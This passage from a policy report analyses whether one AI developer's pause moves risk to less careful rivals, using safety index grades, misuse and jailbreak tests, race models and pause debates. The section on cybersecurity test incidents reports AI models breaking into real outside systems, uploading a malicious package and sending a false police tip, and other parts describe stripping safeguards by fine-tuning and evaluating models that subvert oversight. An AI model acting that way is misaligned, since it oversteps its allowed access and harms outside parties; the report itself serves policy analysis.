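| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

A developer's country does not reliably predict its score. The three companies that failed overall are xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French). On current harms, which covers safety benchmarks and real incidents, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta and xAI. An American company that pauses could therefore lose work to a less careful company in the same country.

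Anthropic's score is nearly six times DeepSeek's, but that doesn't mean k is six, because the experts graded practices and nobody knows how much each practice reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The institute also admits that it is hard to tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, so a company that did careful work in private would get a bad grade. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey, which four of the five lowest-scoring companies didn't do, and for endorsing a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised.

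A published framework isn't proof of caution either. Five of the nine companies have one, including xAI, but the reviewers found that xAI's procedures don't connect a breached threshold to a decision about release. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese company that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy in other countries too.

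The leading companies' advantage appears smallest for the most serious risks. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. One reviewer objected that companies present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. None of the nine had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI said that outside testers finished their work only after its own staff had used the model widely for some time.

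### Testing before release

Leading Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for only 31, and only nine models had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests without publishing the results. The count also gives a minor variant from 2022 as much weight as a current flagship, and it can't be used to set a value for k without the same count for American companies.

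Practice has changed since the index's experts graded it. DeepSeek commissioned the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, for a fee agreed in advance. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. These are better terms than many outside evaluators get. But the assessment came out in November, about three months after the date in the model's name, so it probably couldn't have delayed the launch.

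### Resistance to misuse

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, while the American models complied with 8%. These models are now more than a year old.

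American companies also differ greatly from one another. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of defeating misuse safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four American developers' models. The UK AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Weak safeguards matter less on a model that can't do much damage. In July 2026, the British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, but that it was much worse at hacking than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi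 K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, so these results don't show how often an attacker would succeed with the versions on sale. That depends on how many attempts the safeguards stop. If the American models would otherwise succeed 65% of the time, and Kimi K3 succeeds 10% of the time and never refuses, the relative hazard per attempted attack is:

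| Share of attempts that American safeguards stop | Success with an American model | Success with Kimi K3 | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.5% | 10% | 0.3 |
| 90% | 6.5% | 10% | 1.5 |
| 99% | 0.65% | 10% | 15 |

The top row is realistic for skilled attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. For them, the careless developer's model is less dangerous because it is less capable. The bottom row may be more realistic for someone without special skill who gives up when a model refuses. The table is only a rough guide, because one success in ten attempts is a very small sample and the simulated network had no defenders.

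### Open weights and a shrinking lead

Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of launching the model. After publishing a model's weights, a developer can't ban dangerous users or repair weak safeguards on copies people have downloaded. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October that Kimi had curbed cyber offence, but Moonshot can't make such changes to downloaded copies.

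Users can also remove any safeguards an open model has. Gomes cites a finding by the British institute that someone can do this in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Closed models have had the same weakness. Researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to strip the safeguards from one of its older models for less than $0.20. The difference is that OpenAI can monitor or shut down that service.

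The capability gap that makes open models less dangerous may not last long. CAISI tests from April 2026 put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In June, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a faster convergence, with the performance gap between American and Chinese systems falling from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But scores bunch together as models approach the top of a benchmark, so systems 2% apart can still differ greatly on harder tasks, such as the simulated attack.

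If an open model reaches today's American level next summer, a skilled attacker using it would succeed 65% of the time, twice the 32.5% rate for someone using today's American model with its safeguards on. A long pause at the frontier makes it more likely that an open model will catch up, because the paused company's best model stays the same while open models improve.

*Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that already release highly capable systems with open weights, so a pause at one American company would not necessarily put many more open models into attackers' hands.

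### Legal duties in China and the United States

Chinese law regulates AI developers, although people who oppose slowing down often describe them as free from rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that this description is largely a myth, and it is right about the law. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and those whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) commended Chinese companies for several practices that domestic regulation requires, and noted China's binding rules on labelling and incident reporting.

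The United States has no comparable national law for AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the evaluation process in a June 2026 executive order as voluntary, contested and incomplete. But California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and the federal government can influence developers without a statute. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, so that officials could have its capabilities assessed.

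China has many AI rules, but they do relatively little about catastrophic risk. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around a large AI conference in Shanghai, found that regulators still concentrate on information security and keeping output within state content rules. Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't cover most internal training and testing.

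Chinese officials and researchers have started to pay more attention to these risks. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities were building a benchmark for evaluating models, although the concerns it mentions are data leaks and false answers. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon.

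Several people told the Asia Society that American chip controls make Chinese models less safe by leaving laboratories with less computing power for testing. They want the controls lifted, so they have a reason to say this. If they are right, the controls have raised k.

### When careful companies' models broke into real systems

Soon after the experts received the evidence for the 2026 index, its top-ranked companies had several serious accidents. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity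 incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

Meta confirmed that one of its models had also entered another company's systems during testing, as CNN reported in August. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. This meant that the four highest-scoring companies on the index had all had such a break-in within a few months, and a reputation for caution evidently didn't prevent these accidents.

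These break-ins don't show that the lower-scoring companies are safer. Such a break-in can happen only if a company has a model that is good at hacking and tests it on hacking, and it becomes public only if someone checks the records and reports it. Suppose one company runs 1,000 of these tests and reports four break-ins, a rate of 0.4%, while another runs 20 and reports none. Even if the second company's true rate were 5%, more than twelve times as high, it would have about a 36% chance of getting through 20 tests without a break-in.

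Disclosure therefore distorts the two kinds of evidence in opposite directions. A company that discloses little gets a worse grade on the index but has a cleaner incident record. Anthropic publishes a lot, which makes it look careful on the index and careless in the incident record. Even its reporting has gaps, since it took about two months to detect and report that one of its models had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

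Tests of how models behave avoid some of this problem because they don't depend on what companies choose to reveal. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises a 2025 comparison by Concordia AI, which rated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as consistently low risk. xAI's Grok showed a sharp increase in loss-of-control risk, while several Chinese model families became riskier on misuse and then improved. In December, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. These results suggest that k is above 1 for model behaviour, at least when the receiving developer publishes its weights. They are weaker evidence about accidents inside companies, which also depend on how staff set up and supervise the tests.

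### A range for relative hazard

The ranges below assume the restrained developer is Anthropic or OpenAI and compare its activity with the same amount at another developer. The middle column covers work that moves to another of the four highest-scoring companies, and the right-hand column covers work that moves to a lower-scoring developer, such as xAI or a Chinese company that publishes its model weights.

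| Type of risk | k at another high-scoring company | k at a lower-scoring developer |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents during training and internal testing | 0.7–1.5 | 0.3–3 |
| Misuse by people with little skill | 1–5 | 2–15 |
| Misuse by skilled attackers | 0.7–2 | 0.3–2 |
| Theft of model weights | 0.5–2 | 0–3 |
| Takeover by the first superintelligent system, if that developer builds it | 0.8–1.5 | 1–3 |

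The two rows on misuse have the most evidence. Their right-hand ranges come mainly from the tests of DeepSeek and Kimi K3, but the share of attackers whom American safeguards stop is still a guess. The evidence is mostly about hacking, and k could be quite different for biological weapons.

The range for accidents is mostly a matter of judgement. It goes as low as 0.3 because a weaker model is less able to break out of a test, and as high as 3 because a company that discloses little may also supervise its tests poorly. The range for theft is almost entirely a matter of judgement, since companies don't reveal enough about their security. The low end is zero because nobody needs to steal weights that a developer has already published. The harm from publishing them falls under misuse.

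There is no record to draw on for takeover. The range for high-scoring companies stays close to 1 because the index's reviewers thought none of them had an adequate plan. Someone who believes Anthropic's or OpenAI's safety research will work could defend a much higher figure for developers who do little such research.

The evidence doesn't support using a k of ten for every kind of risk. At k = 15, a pause increases casual misuse once more than about 7% of the activity moves, but at k = 1.5, it reduces total accident risk unless more than about 67% moves. The same pause could therefore increase casual misuse while reducing serious accidents in testing, which a single value of k would not show.

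## How rivals react when one developer slows down

When one developer slows down, even a careless rival adds to total risk only if it does more in response. The rival might speed up because the lead is now within reach or because the competitor's customers and chips have become available. It might carry on as before because it was already working as fast as its staff and computers allowed. It might slow down unintentionally because it feels less pressure or has less to copy. Or it might deliberately copy the restraint because it shares the competitor's fears or because recruits, customers and politicians start to expect restraint from every developer.

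The argument for never stopping assumes that rivals speed up or carry on. Economists and AI researchers have modeled when that is true.

### A race in which caution costs speed

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one matters. The race has four steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum.
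2. Each team chooses its precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's precautions are the probability that its AI works. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 minus its own "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing.

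Suppose A has a capability of 0.9, B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses precautions of 0.8, its score, capability minus precautions, is 0.1. To win, B would have to cut its precautions to just under 0.4. It would then succeed about 40% of the time, and each success would be worth 1 to B. If B lets A win, A succeeds 80% of the time, and each success is worth 0.5 to B. Both options are worth 0.4, so B has no reason to undercut A. If A were any more careful, B would gain by undercutting it. A therefore stays at 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%.

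When teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's precautions equal its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 0.5, A's capability is 0.9 and B's is 0.5, then A leads by 0.4, its precautions are 0.8, and the risk is 20%. The model has no pauses, but a pause by A would resemble a loss of capability. If A falls to 0.6, its lead shrinks to 0.1, its precautions fall to 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. A still wins, and B is no more reckless by nature than A, so the added risk comes from how close they are. If A fell to 0.1, B would lead by 0.4 and the risk would return to 20%.

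More teams usually make the race closer. With two teams, the average gap between the best and second best is a third of the capability range, and with five it is a sixth. Even teams that know nobody's capability take more risks in a crowd. Each expects to win less often, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. These are the risks of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1:

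| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to skimp on safety. Knowing everyone's capability is slightly safer here than knowing only one's own, but the reverse is true when enmity is high and capabilities vary widely. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because a team that takes more risks because it is weak is then less likely to win.

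The model's results depend mostly on the assumptions that only the first AI matters and that cutting precautions makes a team faster. They also depend heavily on the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0.1, a leader with a lead of only 0.1 would take full precautions. The teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so no team can slow down and see whether its rival does the same.

### A race in which firms can respond

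In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose their speed at every moment rather than just once, and each can see the other's progress. Once the leader passes a rising safety threshold, a disaster becomes possible, and it would end both firms' profits.

How rivals react to a slowdown depends on how dangerous racing is. In one modeled example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If racing is equivalent to a constant disaster rate below 0.5, firms that start level can't sustain a slowdown. Above 1, an all-out race breaks down, because a leader gains by slowing briefly even if its rival never does. Between 0.5 and 1, either a race or a slowdown can last, and each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

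At a rate of 0.9, a leader with a small lead earns 0.345 by racing, measured against its initial rate of profit. If it slows down and the rival draws level and keeps racing, it earns 0.340. If the rival draws level and then also slows down, the same formulas give about 0.370. The leader therefore loses 0.005 if the rival keeps racing and gains about 0.025 if the rival slows down too, so slowing down is worth trying if the leader sees more than about a 17% chance that the rival will follow. The parameters are illustrative, but companies that say a pause would be pointless rarely compare what they would lose with the chance that a rival would follow.

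Even in the cooperative outcome, the follower keeps going at full speed until it has caught up. An observer a month into the leader's pause would see no reaction and might wrongly conclude that one developer's restraint doesn't encourage restraint in others. The leader also has to give up its lead to find out whether the follower will slow down.

Information about rivals helps sustain a slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms use it to catch a rival that cheats. If firms can hide new AI models for long enough before deploying them, a cheat can build a large lead before its rival notices, and the slowdown may collapse. Information has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' older model, where teams use it to decide how much risk to take. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the companies have a slowdown to protect.

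A rival has less reason to exploit a pause when the outcome depends heavily on luck, because racing barely improves its chances. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries whose capabilities don't fully determine the winner. If they are level and one races while the other pauses, its formula gives the racer an 82% chance of winning when the uncertainty parameter is 0.1, but only 54% when it is 1.

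### How people behave in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an AI race game with 172 pairs of people. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and immediately paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

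The experiment's preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

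If companies behave like the players, a leader's pause could make its rivals less reckless, because they would see it act cautiously and would be less far behind. The leader might become more reckless after losing its lead. But the players risked only their own winnings, and they had no shareholders, customers or safety staff.

### What followers learn from leaders

None of these models accounts for followers learning from the leader. In practice, followers can learn which methods work from a leading developer's papers, and what customers will pay for from its products. They can also train their own models on the answers its models give, a technique called distillation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any country to keep a lead by deregulating. By the same reasoning, a leader that slows down gives its followers less to learn from and copy.

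The gap between leaders and followers is short. The best measured estimate for a Chinese model is probably still the eight months that U.S. government tests found for DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. American frontier companies are closer together than that. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, so an eight-month lag now means a larger difference in ability than it did in April.

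Some evidence suggests that followers rely on leaders' models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic favours tighter controls on China, so it has an interest in making this reliance look large. The number of exchanges is not a measure of how much they improved anyone's models.

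Imitation has limits. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that smaller models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but little of its ability. DeepSeek had more success in 2025, making smaller models much better at reasoning by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model.

No good estimate exists of how much of a follower's speed comes from copying the leader, but a hypothetical example shows how that share affects the time it takes to catch up. Suppose a follower is eight months behind and moves as fast as the leader, with 60% of its speed coming from its own research and 40% from copying. Suppose also that the benefit of copying shrinks in proportion to the gap. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after about ten months. A follower that started at the same speed but learned nothing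 from the leader would take eight months.

The follower's dependence on the leader therefore adds about two months in this case. It has less effect on a short pause, because the follower can still study everything the leader has already released. Withholding a finished model cuts off its outputs immediately, while pausing training only affects later models.

If Anthropic stops releasing models, DeepSeek can still learn from those of OpenAI and Google, which are nearly as good. A pause by one leading company would therefore barely slow followers, but a joint pause by all the leading American companies might slow them. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, a joint slowdown could last somewhat longer than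 today's lead suggests, because it would slow them too.

### Copying a safety policy

Many rivals copied Anthropic's first safety framework, though mostly after governments asked them to. Williams and Freund point out that these frameworks became a foundation for California's and New York's AI safety laws and the European Union's AI Act. Legislation may be the most durable way to spread restraint, because it also binds companies that would never have volunteered.

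A safety framework can spread among developers without changing what any of them does. Barkett and colleagues note that AI companies define, carry out and enforce their own frameworks. They compare this to the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw. A company can complete every step of such a process and still drift towards disaster.

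When one developer weakens its safety framework, others can follow, as Williams and Freund feared would happen when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. It is unclear whether any company has loosened its framework because Anthropic did. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all written conditions about rivals into their frameworks by April 2025, so even if one of them loosened its framework after Anthropic did, the reason might be competition more than Anthropic's example. Under its new policy, however, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and the cost is comparable.

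A rival that copies a pause reduces its activity, which s measures, while one that copies a safeguard makes each unit of its activity less dangerous, which lowers k. Suppose a rival has 100 units of activity, each three times as dangerous as a unit of the leader's. If it copies a safeguard that makes each unit 5% less dangerous, total risk falls by as much as if the leader had cut 15 units of its own activity.

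### From a pledge to evaluators in the building

The autumn of 2026 is a good test of whether conduct also spreads between developers. On September 12, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, and his AI company had one of the lowest scores on the safety index. No Chinese developer made a similar move.

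Six days later, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access, and have no other significant business with the company.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that by October 15 the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with Accenture, a consulting firm that had formed a large commercial partnership with it in December 2025. That choice appears not to meet the Forum's condition on other business.

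OpenAI followed on November 16 with a narrower version. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company brought in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, with limited access, to investigate whether models try to subvert their own oversight.

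Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

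Outside review of AI developers has kept spreading. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that AI companies have agreed to hire the auditors by December 31. Six companies, including Meta and SpaceX, have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

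Rivals copied Anthropic's practice, at least in part, within about three months. It is harder to say how much credit Anthropic deserves, because they had other reasons to act. The attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the whole industry, elections were approaching, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. But without Anthropic's proposal, they might have chosen a different gesture.

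Evaluators alone don't slow development. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, but OpenAI copied only the inspection, which burdens it far less than a long delay would. Inspection could still make a later slowdown easier to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that face an intermediate risk of disaster can sustain a slowdown only if each can detect the other's cheating soon enough.

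### When restraint is likely to spread

Rivals are most likely to copy a step that is cheap, visible and popular with the people they want to hire or sell to. For example, recruits can ask a company whether it has outside evaluators, and a government can require them. Rivals are less likely to copy a pause because they would lose revenue. A pause is more likely to spread if there are few serious rivals, they fear the same disaster, and each can check what the others are doing. In late 2026, all three conditions held better among American developers than between American and Chinese developers.

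If one company pauses for a few weeks, s is probably close to zero at first. Even rivals willing to cooperate eventually would want to catch up first, and followers would still have plenty of recent models to learn from. The pause could have a larger effect later if it makes a joint agreement or a law more likely.

Rivals are most likely to speed up when they are just behind, believe that the first developer to succeed will take everything, and can move faster by accepting more risk. Their extra work counts towards the leakage rate, L, so an analyst who also entered it as a negative s would count it twice. A long pause announced by one company with a lead of a few weeks comes closest to meeting these conditions. That company may also skip precautions to catch up when it resumes, so a leader that plans to stop alone should decide beforehand which precautions it will keep if it loses the lead.

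## Pauses and rules that bind only some developers

How much time a pause gains depends on how far behind the nearest developer outside the pause is. If only Anthropic stops, the nearest is another American company, usually only months behind. If every American company stops, the nearest is probably a Chinese developer, usually no more than a year behind. If both countries stop, no known developer outside the pause is close to the frontier, and the main worry is a secret programme in a country that agreed to stop.

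| Who has to stop | Who could take up the work | What would hold them back |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Other American frontier companies | Little except their own limits on staff and chips |
| Developers in one US state | The same companies in another state, or rivals based elsewhere | The cost of moving, or the loss of the state's customers if the rule covers sales |
| Developers in the United States | Chinese developers, or American companies' foreign partners | Shortage of chips and export controls |
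| Developers in the United States, China and their main partners | Secret programmes, or developers in countries that didn't sign | Inspections, chip tracking and sanctions |

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, describes a "surgical pause", in which a leading company stops just before AI becomes dangerous and resumes just before rivals catch up. A company with a two-year lead could pause for almost two years, but one with a lead of a few months would have to judge both dates almost perfectly.

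Some state rules are much easier for companies to avoid than others. According to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, legislators in at least 12 states have introduced moratoria on new data centres. A developer can avoid these by building elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that moved across the state line after opposition in Memphis. The institute uses such cases to argue for a federal rule, but a federal moratorium could also push construction to Canada or the Gulf.

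If a national pause stopped American developers from training larger models, they might order fewer chips, and Nvidia would look for buyers abroad. American data centres hold more than 14 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies hold about 2.8 million, so selling Chinese companies chips equal to a tenth of the American total would increase their stock by about half. A country that pauses alone therefore needs export controls even more than one that is racing.

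### What the two sides of the pause debate disagree about

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made one of the best-known cases against a pause in the 2023 debate. Part of that case assumed that a realistic pause would leave some countries out. Belrose predicted that illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would secretly use computers abroad, that the least cautious researchers would join foreign laboratories, perhaps remotely, and that governments outside the pause would increase investment to get ahead.

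Later events support the prediction about computers better than the one about researchers. Chinese companies already train models on chips in Southeast Asia, as Belrose expected illegal laboratories to do. Most American stem cell scientists stayed in the country, but they could find other funding there. A pause that made their work illegal would give AI researchers a stronger reason to leave.

Belrose's other objections would apply even if every country joined and the leakage rate were zero. Safety researchers would have only older models to study. Hardware would keep improving, so AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended. If the price-performance of chips doubled every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing at the end of a ten-year pause. Belrose also feared that enforcing a worldwide ban would require some degree of global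 tyranny.

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, wanted a global pause but worried about getting only a partial one. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), the ideal pause covers new hardware and better algorithms as well as training. Karnofsky feared that regulation in some countries would send researchers to others, and that weak enforcement could create an "honor system", in which people who worry about the risks leave AI development and the rest race ahead. In the report's terms, both would raise k as well as L.

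Karnofsky compared two versions of an American pause. In the first, Congress bans training runs larger than the current ones, with broad public support, until scientists have a convincing way to limit the risks. Karnofsky thought this would probably be good, even with weak enforcement and no sign of international progress, because it would show other countries how serious the threat was. In the second, the pause comes by executive order, is patchily enforced and is likely to end when the other party takes power. Karnofsky thought this would be bad. Both pauses would bind the same country, so the verdict depends mainly on whether the pause would last and lead others to show restraint. Karnofsky had very little confidence in either judgement and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through marriage.

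The campaign group PauseAI agrees with much of what Belrose says about displacement. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong*, it concedes that a national pause could be worse than no pause if it let a worse developer build human-level AI first. PauseAI proposes a treaty backed by economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. The group would track sales of AI chips to find secret projects, and it thinks the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control enough of the supply chain to keep chips from countries that refuse to cooperate.

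Another worry is that less careful companies would catch up during a pause. PauseAI replies that the pause would have no fixed end and would last until developers could prove that AI was safe, so it wouldn't matter who had caught up. This reply holds only if the pause also binds the companies catching up. PauseAI and Belrose therefore both consider a partial pause dangerous, but they disagree about whether governments could agree on a global pause and enforce it.

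In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed AI safety laws. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Press Play To Continue* that a pause was bad policy and worse politics. He expected Congress to pass only a "second-best" pause, if any, which would bind just one country and might leave out export controls and limits on what companies do with models internally.

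Leicht also predicted a slower displacement. A pause might ruin today's AI companies financially, but governments and investors would still know that powerful AI was possible. They would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ones that needed fewer specialised chips and were easier to hide. The next attempt could then begin in a military programme instead of in American companies that outsiders can watch. This scenario is speculative, but chip controls would be less useful against it.

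One supporter of a pause replied that American security officials would oppose stopping alone, so the president would either veto such a law or negotiate an international one. Leicht doubted that these officials would be strong enough to delay a popular pause but not strong enough to kill it. The supporter also pointed out that the data centre bill contains export controls. The bill would ban sales of advanced American chips to countries without comparable protections, which weakens Leicht's objection to it.

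Much of the remaining disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. Leicht thinks things are going fairly well, partly because democracies control the chip supply, and prefers transparency, outside audits and narrowly targeted rules. The supporter of a pause expects the race to end in extinction whoever leads it. If a careful American company and a careless Chinese one would each probably cause a catastrophe, k is close to 1, and displacement matters much less than delay.

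Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong, several of which involve displacement. Work might go underground or shift to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states, a national security exemption might push it into the military, and countries might sign an agreement and then cheat. Even if no work moved, a pause that came too early could discredit later ones, cause a recession, or turn into a permanent ban. It could also leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might reduce.

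A critic of the list objected that many of its items describe a failed pause, so they don't count against one that works. The logic is fair, but legislators have to vote on a bill before they know which kind of pause it will produce. If they think it has a 30% chance of binding every developer and a 70% chance of binding only companies in their own jurisdiction, they have to weigh both outcomes.

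### Whether companies left when governments regulated them

Opponents of state and national rules often warn that companies will leave. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Bloomberg reported that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices. Wiener replied that leaving would make no difference, since the bill covered any company doing business in California, and that the industry had made the same threat about an earlier privacy law.

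Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so OpenAI never had to decide. It leased another large building in San Francisco that autumn. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 a month after announcing that two of his other companies, X and SpaceX, would move their headquarters to Texas. He said the last straw was a different California law, on gender identity in schools. Companies do sometimes leave a state, but someone who only counted departures could have blamed AI regulation for these two moves.

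In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires safety frameworks and incident reports. It took effect in January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. This is good evidence that disclosure rules don't drive frontier companies away, but poor evidence about whether a pause would, because most of these companies already published frameworks and the law required little that was new.

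OpenAI's stay in California was also part of a bargain. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving because state officials might block the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied having plans to move. The following month, California's attorney general allowed the restructuring and announced that OpenAI had committed to remain in the state. A company's threat to leave can therefore affect a regulator's decision even if the company stays.

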